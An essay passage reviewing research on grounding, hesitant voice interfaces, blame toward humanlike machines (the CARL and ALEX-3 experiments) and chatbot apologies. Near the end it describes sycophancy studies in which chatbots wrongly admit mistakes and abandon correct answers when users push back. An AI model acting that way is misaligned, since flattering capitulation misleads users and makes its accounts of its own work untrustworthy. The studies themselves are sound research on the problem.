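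People often show that they have understood without saying so. They nod, keep paying attention, or say "uh huh". A relevant reply is also evidence, since someone who answers a question sensibly has probably understood it. When precision matters, people check more explicitly. In another of Clark and Brennan's recordings, one person reads out part of a book's identification number, "F six two", the other repeats it, and the first confirms it. A booking line makes the same check when it confirms details, and the check doesn't seem robotic between people.

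Brennan (1998), in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, uses grounding to question the choice between tools and conversation. She agrees with Shneiderman that direct manipulation makes computers easier to use, but for a different reason. She argues that the features that make it easy, such as small steps with immediate results, also make conversation work. A file that moves when you drag it gives you evidence that the computer has registered your action, much as "uh huh" shows that a listener has registered what you said.

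She points out that Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, one of the first programs to work this way, was supposed to be conversational. Sutherland presented it in 1963. It let people draw on a screen with a stylus, and he described its users and the computer as conversing through line drawings. Direct manipulation grew out of this program.

By contrast, the old typed commands used language but gave users very little evidence of what the computer had done. Brennan describes a man named Don who types a command to copy a report into a folder called "public", and then another to copy a budget there. Each time, the computer shows only that it is ready for the next command. Don has forgotten to create the folder, so the computer copies the report to a file called "public" and then overwrites it with the budget, which he discovers later. Don's forgetfulness was one cause of the error, but a person taking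 the same instructions would probably have asked which folder he meant.

Graphical interfaces can fail in the same way. *A Collaborative Model of Feedback in Human-Computer Interaction* (Pérez-Quiñones and Sibert, 1996) describes a file manager in which users deleted files by dragging them to a picture of a bin. After each deletion, the program paused briefly without showing that it was busy, then moved the remaining icons to fill the gap. A user who reached for the next file during the pause could pick up the wrong one. This would look like her mistake to anyone watching, but the program had appeared ready when it wasn't.

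Brennan concludes that an interface succeeds by helping people ground what they do, whether it looks like a tool or an agent. This considerably weakens the opposition between the two views, since the restaurant's card and its spoken confirmation both help in this way. She also thinks a tool becomes more like an agent once it breaks down or needs more information, because people then have to communicate with it. Wallis wanted machines that could negotiate for a similar reason.

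The two views still differ over blame. Through grounding, people can agree on what one of them said without agreeing on who caused the confusion. Barbara and Alan, for example, never discuss whether he mumbled or she wasn't listening. The difference between the views matters mainly when nobody catches an error in time, as when a caller arrives at a full restaurant and wants to know who is responsible.

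### Sounding unsure

Most voice systems sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. *Embrace your incompetence! Designing appropriate CUI communication through an ecological approach* (Becker, Doyle and Edwards, 2022; CUI means "conversational user interface") proposes that these systems should sound less certain. Like Moore, Becker and colleagues worry about a voice that leads users to expect more than the system can do. They want to keep the human voice and add the signs of doubt that people give, such as "um", a pause, "I might be wrong" or a nervous laugh, whereas some researchers would make machines sound more like machines.

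They support this with studies of synthetic speech, in which listeners recognised hesitations and words such as "well" as signs of uncertainty and didn't find the voice any less natural. They didn't test whether people who hear these signs catch more errors, which is what the booking line needs. Skantze's walkers felt less successful when their guide admitted a failure, but a hint of doubt beforehand may bother people less than an admission afterwards.

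Ordinary conversation offers a good precedent for this idea. Clark and Brennan describe a speaker who identifies a picture as a person ice skating with two arms, and raises her voice at the end as if asking a question. This invites the listener to say if the description isn't good enough. A phone system that said "Thursday?" in the same rising tone would make it easy for the caller to say no, and would acknowledge in advance that the mistake might be its own.

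Hesitation is informative only if it matches the system's real uncertainty. A phone system that says "um" at random intervals sounds more human but gives the caller no information. Hesitating only when the confidence score is low is more useful, although RoomLine's false rejections show how unreliable such scores can be. Becker and colleagues treat embarrassment and uncertainty together as signs of incompetence, but the two raise different problems. A recogniser's uncertainty can be measured, so a hesitation can reflect it accurately, but an embarrassed laugh suggests a feeling that few designers would say the system has.

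### Language models that do not ask

Large language models seldom register a no-match, so they have to decide when to check what a person meant. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models perform when people explain what they want a little at a time.

They took tasks with complete instructions, such as writing code or solving a mathematical problem, and split each set of instructions into pieces. A simulated user then gave the model one piece per message. They ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, which performed 39 per cent worse on average than when they received the complete instructions at the start. Models that got all the pieces in one message did nearly as well as with the original instructions, so the splitting itself did little harm.

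The models tended to answer too early. They filled the gaps with assumptions, produced a full solution and built on it even after later messages had shown that the assumptions were wrong. In Clark and Brennan's terms, they went on to the next step without establishing that they had understood the last one. The models date from 2025 or earlier and their successors are much more capable, so the figure is likely to differ today. The users were also simulated, and a person might have objected sooner.

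The researchers advised users to gather everything into one message and start again when a conversation goes wrong. This probably works, but it leaves all the repair to the user, who may only have explained herself in the order things occurred to her.

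## Whether a humanlike machine takes blame away from people: experiments from 1982 to 2026

When a machine makes a mistake, its user may blame the machine, herself, or whoever built or bought it. Shneiderman predicted that the more a computer seems to have a mind, the less responsible its users will feel for failures. His prediction combines the claim that people will blame such a machine more with the claim that they will therefore blame themselves less. A driver who follows her satnav into a river might blame a chatty satnav more than a plain one, and still blame herself just as much for not looking at the road. Experiments since 1982 give fair support to the idea that people hold machines partly responsible, and much weaker support to the idea that they blame themselves less as a result.

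### CARL and the Mechanical Teaching-Aid

Quintanar, Crowell and colleagues (1982), in *Human-computer interaction*, ran an early test at the University of Notre Dame. The psychologist Fritz Heider had argued in 1944 that people more readily see persons than things as the causes of events. If he was right, a student who failed a quiz given by a humanlike computer might attribute some of the failure to the computer and feel less need to work harder. The team thought this worth checking because some teaching programs already called themselves "I".

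They wrote two versions of a program that quizzed psychology students at a terminal. One introduced itself as CARL, short for "Computer Assist for Remote Learning". It greeted each student by first name, varied its wording, and asked students to think of the Enter key as its doorbell. The other called itself the Mechanical Teaching-Aid. It gave each student a number, accepted only numbers in reply to its questions, and responded to a yes with "AFFIRMATION REGISTERED". The reading and the quiz questions were the same in both.

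CARL's script even blamed the terminal for making students press Enter after every answer, calling it "just a dumb machine (unlike you and me)".

The team assigned 26 volunteers to the two versions at random. Each student had 17 minutes to study a textbook chapter on psychotherapy, too little time to learn it properly, and then answered 16 difficult questions. After up to an hour of further study, the student took a second quiz on the same ideas. The students then rated how much various things, including themselves and the computer, had affected their results. They saw the first quiz as a relative failure and the second as a relative success.

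Students in both groups thought they had affected their own results more than the computer had, but those who used CARL rated the computer's influence somewhat higher than the other group did. The *t* statistic, which measures a difference against the scatter in the ratings, was 1.83 for the first quiz and 1.89 for the second. With 26 students, these differences are significant if the test looks only for a difference in the predicted direction (a one-tailed test, which requires a *t* above about 1.71), but not if it looks for a difference in either direction (which requires a *t* above about 2.06).

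The result passes the lenient test but not the strict one. The team had predicted the direction, which makes the lenient test defensible, but they wrote that the figures only "marginally supported" their prediction. If the groups were equal in size, the gap was about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which would be large if it were real. But with so few students, the data are consistent with anything from no difference to one twice that size.

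Quintanar and colleagues also doubted that they had tested their idea properly. Students mostly blamed their poor first result on the short study time, which the experiment had imposed, so there was little blame left to place on the computer.

The ratings also measured influence, which is closer to causing something than to being at fault for it. CARL's students rated it as having extra influence over both the quiz they did well on and the one they did badly on, by about the same margin. They may have thought that a talkative teacher has more effect on results, whether good or bad.

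The team reported no evidence that CARL's students held themselves less responsible for their performance, although Shneiderman's textbook *Designing the User Interface* says that students felt less responsible with the humanlike version. The paper's abstract mentions an effect on "feelings of responsibility", but that effect comes from comparing how students rated the computer.

CARL's students scored higher on both quizzes, thought for longer before answering, and spent longer looking over the questions they got wrong. Heider's idea had suggested instead that students who could blame the computer would make less effort. Quintanar and colleagues thought CARL might have worked a little like an audience, which can spur people on, but they hadn't measured whether the students felt watched.

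The students found CARL less honest than the Mechanical Teaching-Aid. The team suggested that people associate machinery with objectivity, and compared the finding to students' complaints about unfair exams. The students may also have been right, because CARL told them it was busy with other things and pleased to meet them, and neither was true in the ordinary sense.

One odd result goes against Shneiderman's worry that humanlike machines hide the people behind them. Students who used CARL, the friendly program, thought the experimenter's likes and dislikes had helped their scores, while the other group thought they had made little difference. The experimenter had taken care to show no favour, and by the paper's own figures the difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, the friendly program made students more aware of the person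 behind it.

### Interviews, similar computers and talking cars

Batya Friedman had recommended direct manipulation on moral grounds. For *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), she and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students, who should have been among the people least prone to confusion about responsibility. Of these students, 83 per cent credited computers with making decisions or having intentions, and 21 per cent (six students) consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. The study didn't compare humanlike machines with plain ones, so it can't show whether the design made a difference. But if some computer science students think this way about ordinary computers, a plain design doesn't seem to prevent it.

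In *Are Computers Scapegoats?* (1998), Youngme Moon and Clifford Nass varied the computer's apparent personality. People tend to take credit for success and blame something else for failure. Moon and Nass found that people gave the computer more credit for success and less blame for failure when its personality resembled their own. Taken alone, this study might suggest that giving a machine a personality like the user's makes the user more willing to accept blame.

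Both studies date from a time when a computer with a personality was a novelty. If social responses fade with familiarity, as Heyselaar suspected when she failed to reproduce the Stanford politeness effect, people today might not place extra blame on a program like CARL.

More recent experiments ask people to judge invented accidents. Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy, in *Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (2023), described a driver who either avoided an accident or didn't, in a car with an AI assistant that spoke, an AI assistant that signalled by touch, or a simple warning device with no AI. Participants said that all three were just tools, but they gave a share of the responsibility to the AI assistants and not to the simple device. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke.

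These results fit neither view well. Shneiderman hoped that people who saw a machine as a tool would take responsibility themselves, but these participants called the assistant a tool and still held it partly responsible. Those who expect a voice to make a machine a social actor have to explain why participants treated the silent assistant the same way. The label "AI" seems to have been enough for participants to assign it some responsibility. They also gave the assistants more credit when the driver avoided the accident than blame when he didn't, so they weren't just looking for a scapegoat.

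Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) comes closest to testing Shneiderman's explanation. Joo asked people about moral wrongs involving an AI, based on real events, and found that those who saw more of a human mind in the AI blamed it more. They also gave the company involved a smaller share of the blame when they had to divide it between the parties, but they blamed the company no less when they rated each party separately.

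The results therefore depend heavily on how the question is asked. If people have to divide a fixed amount of blame, any share that goes to the machine must come from somebody else. But people don't always think of blame as a fixed amount. A restaurant manager who learns that the booking line has been mishearing callers may blame the software and also be angrier with whoever bought it. A study that makes people divide up responsibility, as the largest recent experiment did, will tend to find that machines take it away from people.

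### ALEX-3 on the organisation chart

Companies have started to give AI systems job titles. In 2024 the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees". After a backlash, it withdrew some of the rights it had planned for them, according to Rogelberg's 2026 Fortune article, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*.

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. Of these managers, 31 per cent worked for organisations whose leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their employer listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. Wiles works at Boston University, and her co-authors work at Boston Consulting Group's research institute.

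The paper describes an imaginary AI agent called Heath Ledger, which works in a finance department and has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, writes a short memo on any discrepancies, and recommends whether to pay. A human manager has to approve each payment. The software may be much the same as an ordinary AI tool, but its formal role gives the manager a reason to think of the memo as somebody else's work.

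In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained why this might matter. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, she said, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that "Steve made a mistake". Some firms already talk like this. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart* that one manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin, and said that when something goes wrong, people there ask why Kevin made a mistake. An AI agent can't lose a bonus, so Wiles and her colleagues describe a gap between whoever people think is responsible and whoever can face consequences.

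To test the effect of the label, the team invited the managers back about a week later to review five documents, all containing planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. They had 20 minutes to find as many errors as they could. Of the 857 managers who took part, the team dropped 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

Participants in the same field all saw the same documents, but the team gave them different accounts of who had drafted them. One group read that they had used an AI tool. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on their department's organisation chart. The third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee in the same position.

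The team scored each manager's review with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the errors she caught with the share of her flags that were correct, so she can't get a good score by flagging everything. Managers who thought they were checking a tool's work averaged 0.48 and caught about 41 per cent of the errors. That is a poor result for people who review such documents in their jobs, though they may have run out of time.

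After the review, managers could ask for somebody else to check the documents. Nearly all of them did when asking carried no risk, so the researchers added a version in which a manager who asked won three tickets if she had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if she had caught more than half. Each manager also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents between herself, her team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else.

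The table shows the results for the tool label and how they changed when the drafts came from an "AI employee". The last two columns cover only managers whose organisations already had AI agents on a chart.

| Measure | Tool label, all managers | Change with "AI employee" | Tool label, AI already on chart | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
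| Asked for another review, at a price | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability given to herself | 59% | −1.5 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability given to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

For managers as a whole, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results. The margin of error for accuracy runs from about 4 points worse to about 3 points better, so the experiment rules out an average fall as big as the 7 points found in the smaller group. The accountability result is less conclusive, because the true change could be anywhere from a loss of nearly 7 points for the manager to a gain of nearly 4.

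Even the tool got 14 per cent of the accountability, much as Longin's driving assistants shared responsibility with the people who used them. Managers kept between 56 and 59 per cent for themselves, whoever had drafted the documents. When the drafter was Alex the human, most of the points that might have gone to an AI went to the team.

The average may slightly understate the effect of the label, because managers who didn't take in the story could hardly respond to it. About a quarter of the managers in the tool group couldn't correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents, compared with about a tenth of those who had read about ALEX-3.

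### How far to trust the subgroup

Wiles and colleagues expected the label to matter only where managers found it believable, and they treat an organisation chart that includes AI as a sign that managers do. This is reasonable, since a manager who has never met an AI employee may take ALEX-3 as a figure of speech, while one who works with an AI employee every day already has habits for dealing with it. But if researchers divide a sample in enough ways, some part of it will show an effect by chance, so it matters whether Wiles and colleagues chose this division before they saw the results.

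The public record doesn't settle whether the team planned the comparison by organisation chart in advance. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the experiment on 6 January 2026, three days before it began. The public entry lists five kinds of outcome, including error detection and requests for review, but mentions neither the organisation charts nor accountability. The detailed analysis plan isn't public, though the paper says the team registered an outcome about how managers assign responsibility. Heil, in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post about a later version of the paper, says the division by organisation chart was not the primary one the team had registered. It is safest to treat the result as a promising lead that needs retesting.

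The difference between the two kinds of organisation is clearest for requests for review, where chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. For accuracy, the figure is about three in a hundred. The evidence is weakest for the shift in accountability, the finding that bears most directly on blame. There the figure is between five and ten in a hundred, which most researchers wouldn't call statistically significant.

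The nine points may also overstate the shift. The statistical model estimates what managers in these organisations normally do by combining those who read about the AI tool with those who read about Alex the human. This makes the estimates more precise, but it also raises the baseline, because the managers who checked Alex's work kept more of the accountability themselves.

The paper's averages, without its statistical adjustments, allow a rough direct comparison of the two AI labels. In organisations with AI on the chart, managers gave themselves about 51 per cent of the accountability with the tool and about 46 per cent with ALEX-3. With only about 60 managers under each label, chance could easily produce this drop of 5 points rather than 9. Accuracy falls by about 5 points instead of 7. Requests for another review still rise by about 19 points, so that result holds up better.

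The team randomly assigned the labels but not the organisation charts. Organisations with AI agents on their charts were larger and more often in technology or finance, and their managers used AI more. Any of these differences might explain why the label mattered in those organisations. The team checked daily AI use, company size and whether the company was in technology, and found that none of them reproduced the whole pattern.

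Splitting firms by size does reproduce part of the pattern, though. In firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the "AI employee" label lowered the manager's accountability by about 6 points and raised the AI's by about 5.5. In larger firms it had almost no effect. The label also shifted accountability in firms with AI on the organization chart, but those firms are more often large, so it is hard to find a simple explanation for both results. The label may work for different reasons in the two groups, or one or both results may be noise.

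The stories also differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool and had drafted the documents with it themselves. ALEX-3 had drafted the documents itself and had been on the team for six months. People would check the output of an unfamiliar tool more carefully than the work of a colleague of six months, human or not. Being told that you drafted something also gives you a reason to feel accountable for it. These differences are partly what it means to call something an employee, so they aren't a flaw for every purpose, but a company can't expect the same effect from just giving its software a name.

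### Passing on the work

Wiles told HCAMag that managers who asked for more reviews were "just kind of kicking it down the road". According to Heil, the later version of the paper calls this a "hot potato" effect. The paper argues that asking for another review can feel safe because it leaves a record that the manager didn't sign off alone.

One result in the March draft makes this look less like buck-passing. The team measured how often managers made the right choice, which meant asking for a review when they had caught few errors and declining one when they had caught most. In organisations with AI on the org chart, the "AI employee" label raised the share of right choices by about 17 points. The managers had missed more errors, so more of them needed the review they asked for, whatever their motives. The experiment ended with that choice, so nobody knows whether a second reviewer would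 have caught what they missed.

An extra review is better than having a manager miss most of the errors and sign off anyway, although it takes a colleague's time, and the errors may survive both reviews if the colleague also assumes that somebody else has checked. A firm that read only the headline finding might discourage managers from asking for reviews, which could make things worse.

The managers also treated ALEX-3 differently from Alex. When the drafter was human, 66 per cent would have given such an assistant at least some authority to make decisions, compared with 43 per cent for the AI tool and about 48 per cent for the AI employee. About 92 per cent would have coached Alex to do better, compared with 84 per cent for the tool and 87 per cent for ALEX-3. That last difference, between the tool and ALEX-3, could easily be chance.

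This matters if treating a machine as a social actor is meant to improve how people deal with its errors. When a colleague makes a mistake, people usually blame him and help him do better next time. The managers with AI on the chart seemed more ready to hold ALEX-3 accountable, but the label made them no more likely to coach it. Blame does the firm little good if nobody corrects the problem. If the mistake came from a badly written instruction, coaching ALEX-3 might not have helped much either, because somebody would have to change the instruction.

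### How the result reached the public

Many people who have heard of this experiment probably don't know that it found no effect on average. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a Harvard Business Review article by members of the research team, refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers. It reports that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was framed as an employee, and that individual accountability dropped by 9 percentage points. It doesn't mention that these figures describe only managers with AI already on the chart. More than 1,200 managers answered the survey, but the final experiment had 813, of whom perhaps 190 were in the group that the figures describe.

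A summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues on the website of BCG's institute is more careful, claiming only that humanising AI "can" shift accountability and reduce the quality of review, but it too leaves out the average result. Rogelberg's Fortune article reports the effects as if they held for everybody who read about an AI employee, and its headline adds that AI employees make human workers "sloppier and lazier". The reporter is not solely to blame, since the people who ran the experiment had also left out the average result.

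Other accounts were accurate. Krass, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, says the differences between the groups were generally too small to be significant and then describes the subgroup. HCAMag, a magazine for human resources managers, says the label barely mattered for most managers. Heil reports the average result before the subgroup and warns that some of the estimates are noisy.

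The reported size of the effect also varies. The March draft gives a 16 per cent fall in accuracy for the subgroup, Heil reports 17 per cent fewer errors detected, and BCG says 18 per cent. HCAMag, describing a version published in July 2026, gives about 16 per cent. These differences are trivial and probably reflect changes in the analysis or the measure.

Rogelberg's account and the March draft differ more on job security. Rogelberg reports that people given an AI employee were 7 per cent more concerned about AI replacing them and had 10 per cent less trust in how their employers would use it. In the March draft, the employee label had no detectable effect on worries about job security. In the survey, managers whose own leaders talked about AI as a teammate did worry more and trust less, but this is a correlation, and those leaders may give people other reasons to worry. Rogelberg's figures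 may come from a measure that isn't in the draft.

### What a company could do about it

Matthew Kropp, one of the BCG researchers, told Fortune that companies needn't stop naming AI systems or putting them on charts, but should manage the effects. The team recommends setting minimum standards for review and giving every agent a human owner who answers for its work. Wiles told HCAMag that if an agent does something wrong, its owner should be held responsible.

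This is sensible and resembles Maes's rule that people should take responsibility for their agents, but the experiment didn't test it. The managers already knew that they supervised ALEX-3 and had to sign off on its drafts, so they were in effect its owners. Those with AI on the chart still seem to have checked less carefully. A stricter test would be to tell some managers that their own names would appear on any error, and see whether they caught more errors.

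Calling the AI a tool again might not be enough either. In organisations that put AI on their organisational chart, managers gave the AI 19 per cent of the accountability even when they thought it was only a tool, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere. Working with AI employees may have already changed how these managers thought, or organisations that already think this way may be the ones that put AI on their charts.

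The two main experiments also tested different things. CARL talked to its students and gave them a slight sense that it had affected their results, but they checked their answers more carefully too. ALEX-3 had a name and a place in the hierarchy but did not talk to the managers who reviewed its drafts. Wallis wants a machine to admit mistakes, explain them and dispute whose fault they were, but neither CARL nor ALEX-3 did any of these.

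## When a chatbot apologises

Today's chatbots admit mistakes as soon as a user complains. They usually apologise and often explain the mistake too, but they seldom dispute whose fault it was.

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) give some typical cases in *Chatbot apologies*. One user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer it gave the other day had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry and wanted "to help make things right", although this was the first message of the conversation and it had only the user's word for what had happened. Another user asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon, and it described a tall, lean man. When the user asked why it had assumed the surgeon was a man, Gemini said the user was absolutely right, though they had only asked a question, and confessed to "a subconscious bias".

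### What an apology is for

Suppose a human receptionist at the restaurant writes down Thursday for a caller who said Tuesday. If she apologises properly, she admits her mistake, shows regret, and promises to do better, perhaps by reading dates back to callers. The philosopher Nick Smith, whose work Magnus and colleagues draw on, lists twelve features of the weightiest apologies, most of which elaborate on one of these three elements. He also expects the person apologising to be the one at fault, and to mean it rather than repeat what somebody told her to say. Smith presents the list as an ideal, and many good apologies fall short of it.

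A language model can do much of what admitting an error requires. In a text chat, it works from a record of what both sides wrote, which Suchman's photocopier did not have, so it can point to the message in which the user asked for Tuesday and to its own reply about Thursday.

The model's explanations of why it went wrong are less reliable. One user asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. It said it couldn't provide any, and when the user asked why, it said that links might infringe copyright or look like an endorsement. The user replied that these excuses made no sense. Llama then said that its training data contained no links, that it had instructions not to give any, and that it shouldn't have brought up copyright. Magnus and colleagues think this last apology acknowledged what had gone wrong in the conversation better than the earlier ones did. That is true,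 but the user had no way to tell whether the second explanation was any better than the first.

Regret is harder still. Magnus and colleagues write that sympathetic phrases from a chatbot are "just more words", because the chatbot feels nothing. Some people are less sure of that, but there is also a practical difficulty. A person's regret gives us some reason to expect her to take more care, but a chatbot's gives us much less, since the model may produce the same phrases just as readily after its next mistake.

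A chatbot can keep some promises until the conversation ends. If it apologises for quoting prices in dollars, it can use euros from then on. But it may fail to keep even this promise in a long conversation. OpenAI (2025) explains in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that ChatGPT may cut parts of a conversation that is too long for the model to process, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

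A chatbot's apology changes nothing in the model after the conversation ends, so the next user may get the same wrong answer. Some products save notes about a user between conversations, which lets the chatbot keep small promises to that user. Only the company can promise everyone else that the mistake won't happen again, because only it can retrain the model, rewrite its instructions or add a step that asks the user to confirm.

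Magnus and colleagues go further and argue that a chatbot can't apologise at all. An apology is an act, like an umpire's call, and only someone with the right standing can perform it. They consider a way round this, based on the philosopher Fintan Mallory's idea that people who take information from chatbots are playing a useful game of make-believe. If a friend tells you to look up from Orion's belt, you needn't believe in a giant hunter to find the right part of the sky. Likewise, you can learn about the world by treating a chatbot's output as if it were someone's testimony. They accept this for statements, at least for the sake of argument, but not for apologies, because if you pretend that a chatbot is sorry, you learn only about the chatbot you have imagined.

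This seems right about regret. But most apologies also make factual claims, such as "I confused your time zone with New York's", which a user can often check. So even by this argument, a chatbot's explanation could be useful when its "sorry" is empty.

### Three ways of saying sorry

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz then worked with researchers at IBM and others to find out which apologies people prefer. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 paid online participants short conversations between a chatbot and an imaginary user called Alice. They studied how people react to the words of an apology and set aside the question of whether a chatbot can really apologise.

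The chatbot made three kinds of mistake. In one conversation, Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. She asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, it recommended a research paper that didn't exist, an error often called a hallucination. In the third, it gave a time for her reservation that looked wrong, apparently because of a time zone mix-up.

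After Alice objected, participants chose between two replies that opened with different apologies and then corrected the mistake in identical words. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one added a cause, such as the time zone or patterns in the training data. An empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might have affected Alice, such as by wasting her time. Each participant saw every pair of apologies for every mistake.

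| Mistake | Order of preference | Which differences were statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All of them |
| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both others, which were about level |
| Invented research paper | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Across all the conversations, people liked explanatory apologies best and rote ones least. About half of those who picked an explanation said they were glad to have it. One didn't want to be "left in the dark". The most common complaint from those who rejected it was too much detail, and about one in eight said it made excuses or shifted the blame.

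That complaint mattered most for the career advice, where the chatbot said that its assumption came from stereotypes in its training data. This explanation is plausible, but some participants took it as an attempt to get out of trouble. Ashktorab and colleagues advise designers to give the context without excusing the behaviour and to take clear responsibility. This is hard to do, since some listeners may hear the same explanation as an excuse. Participants also disagreed about whether the advice was a serious mistake. Two in five called it minor, and one thought Alice was being "overly sensitive".

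Preferences also depended on the person, and roughly followed the two views of machines. People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, while those who didn't tended to prefer the rote ones. People who wanted to understand and control what a chatbot does preferred explanations, as someone using a tool might. But, perhaps surprisingly, people who thought chatbots had less of a mind were also more likely to choose the empathic apology. The team speculates that sympathetic wording makes up for what these people think the chatbot lacks.

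One limit of the experiment is that participants were reading about somebody else's problem, and Alice always ended by saying that the correction sounded right and thanking the chatbot. No version corrected the mistake without apologising, so we can't tell whether any of the apologies was better than none. Most of the people who chose the rote apology liked it because it was short, which suggests that some of them would have been happy with only the correct time. The chatbot was also wrong every time, even in the one question where it insisted it was right, which was there to check that participants were paying attention.

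### Code, programmers and companies

Ashktorab and colleagues also asked how much control chatbots have over what they do and how responsible they are for it. The average answer was about 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. When participants explained their answers, 39 per cent said that a chatbot is only code and does what it is programmed to do, and 31 per cent held the people who make and use it responsible. Another 30 per cent said that a machine without consciousness can't be morally accountable.

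These percentages don't measure blame, because somebody who says that a chatbot is only code may be naming the cause of the mistake while denying that the code is at fault, which leaves open who is. The team writes that participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company, but gives no figure for companies. So the study doesn't show how much users blame the company that sells the chatbot, which is often the only party that could compensate them.

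When participants commented on the biased advice, 12 per cent mentioned how someone had programmed the chatbot and 9 per cent mentioned flaws in its training data. For the wrong reservation time, 12 per cent attributed the mistake to the user, suggesting, for instance, that she might have been unclear.

### The assistant that blamed its engineers

An earlier experiment varied whom the machine blamed. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022), 37 people, mostly young women, ordered items from shopping lists through five simulated voice assistants. Each assistant got one item wrong because the item's name had two meanings. For example, it might offer a hair bow instead of an archery bow. The user pointed out the mistake, and the assistant got it right on the second attempt.

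One assistant then carried on without apologising. The other four apologised, either seriously or with a joke, and either took the blame or blamed someone else. Those that took the blame said "I confused the items" and explained that the word had more than one meaning. The rest said the engineering team "must have made an error" in the system.

Participants rated the assistant that apologised seriously and took the blame as the most intelligent and likeable. They liked it more than the one that didn't apologise (4.26 against 3.81 out of 5), but the experiment found no clear difference between the two in perceived intelligence, satisfaction or willingness to use the assistant again. Participants were clearly less willing to use the assistant that seriously blamed its engineers than the one that didn't apologise (3.24 against 3.81). With 37 participants, the experiment could have missed smaller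 benefits of a good apology, but its evidence against bad apologies is stronger than its evidence for good ones.

In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) cite a similar finding that people prefer robots that blame themselves to robots that blame the user or the team. Mahmood and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kim and Song in which the more effective apology depended on how the machine presented itself. A program with a human icon that called itself "I" regained more trust by accepting full responsibility, while a program that looked like a computer and called itself an algorithm did better when it put part of the blame on something outside itself. A program that presents itself as a tool may therefore not need to accept all the blame.

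These results are hard to treat as advice about blame. Many of Ashktorab's participants thought that the people behind a chatbot were responsible for it, and they were surely right. Yet in both experiments some people disliked an apology that pointed away from the machine. The engineers who gave the shopping assistant no way to ask "hair or archery?" deserve much more blame than the assistant does. But the participants had some reason for their dislike, because the assistant guessed wrong over a word with two meanings, not because of last night's update. They might have accepted an accurate apology, such as "This shop's software doesn't check which kind of bow you mean", with a button for reporting the problem, but neither experiment included one.

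A company that adjusts its chatbot to get good ratings will probably find that users rate "my mistake" higher than "our developers didn't test this". The apology is polite, and it leaves out the company's role in the error. Shneiderman collected headlines with the same omission, but here the chatbot produces the wording.

The assistant's voice matters as well. Mahmood and Huang (2023), in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants*, compared assistants that apologised with assistants that offered a ten-dollar credit. Stedtler and Leventi report that men in this study preferred apologetic assistants with female voices to those with male voices. They worry that such machines teach people to expect women to smooth things over, and they cite evidence that habits formed with robots carry over to people. They also cite a finding that men liked male robots that refused a morally questionable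 order but didn't like female ones that did. If this finding generalises, a machine that disputes a complaint may be received less well with a female voice than with a male one, even if it uses the same words.

### Apologising when right

Users also object to correct answers. If the chatbot apologises then, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one and takes the blame for a mistake it didn't make.

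Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked five chatbots factual questions, then said they didn't think the answer was right and asked whether the chatbot was sure. The worst of the five, an early version of Claude, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of the questions.

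*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) later put mathematical and medical questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then contradicted their answers, sometimes flatly and sometimes with citations. The models changed their answers to agree in 58 per cent of cases. In about 44 per cent of all cases they went from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15 per cent from a right answer to a wrong one. At most about 56 per cent of cases can therefore have begun with a right answer, so the models abandoned at least a quarter of their right answers. Objections with citations were the most likely to make a model abandon a right answer. These models are now old, and newer ones may well give in less often.

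Giving way is often right, as the 44 per cent shows. A model trained never to back down would have kept all those wrong answers. Users need a chatbot whose apologies depend on whether it was wrong.

To see why, suppose that users object to 100 answers, of which 40 were wrong. If the chatbot apologises every time, the apology doesn't help a user judge whether she was right to object, because the chance that she was is still 40 per cent after she reads it. Now suppose that a better chatbot apologises for 38 of the 40 wrong answers and 6 of the 60 right ones. When it apologises, the chance that the answer was wrong is 38 in 44, or 86 per cent. When it doesn't, the chance that the answer was right is 54 in 56, or 96 per cent.

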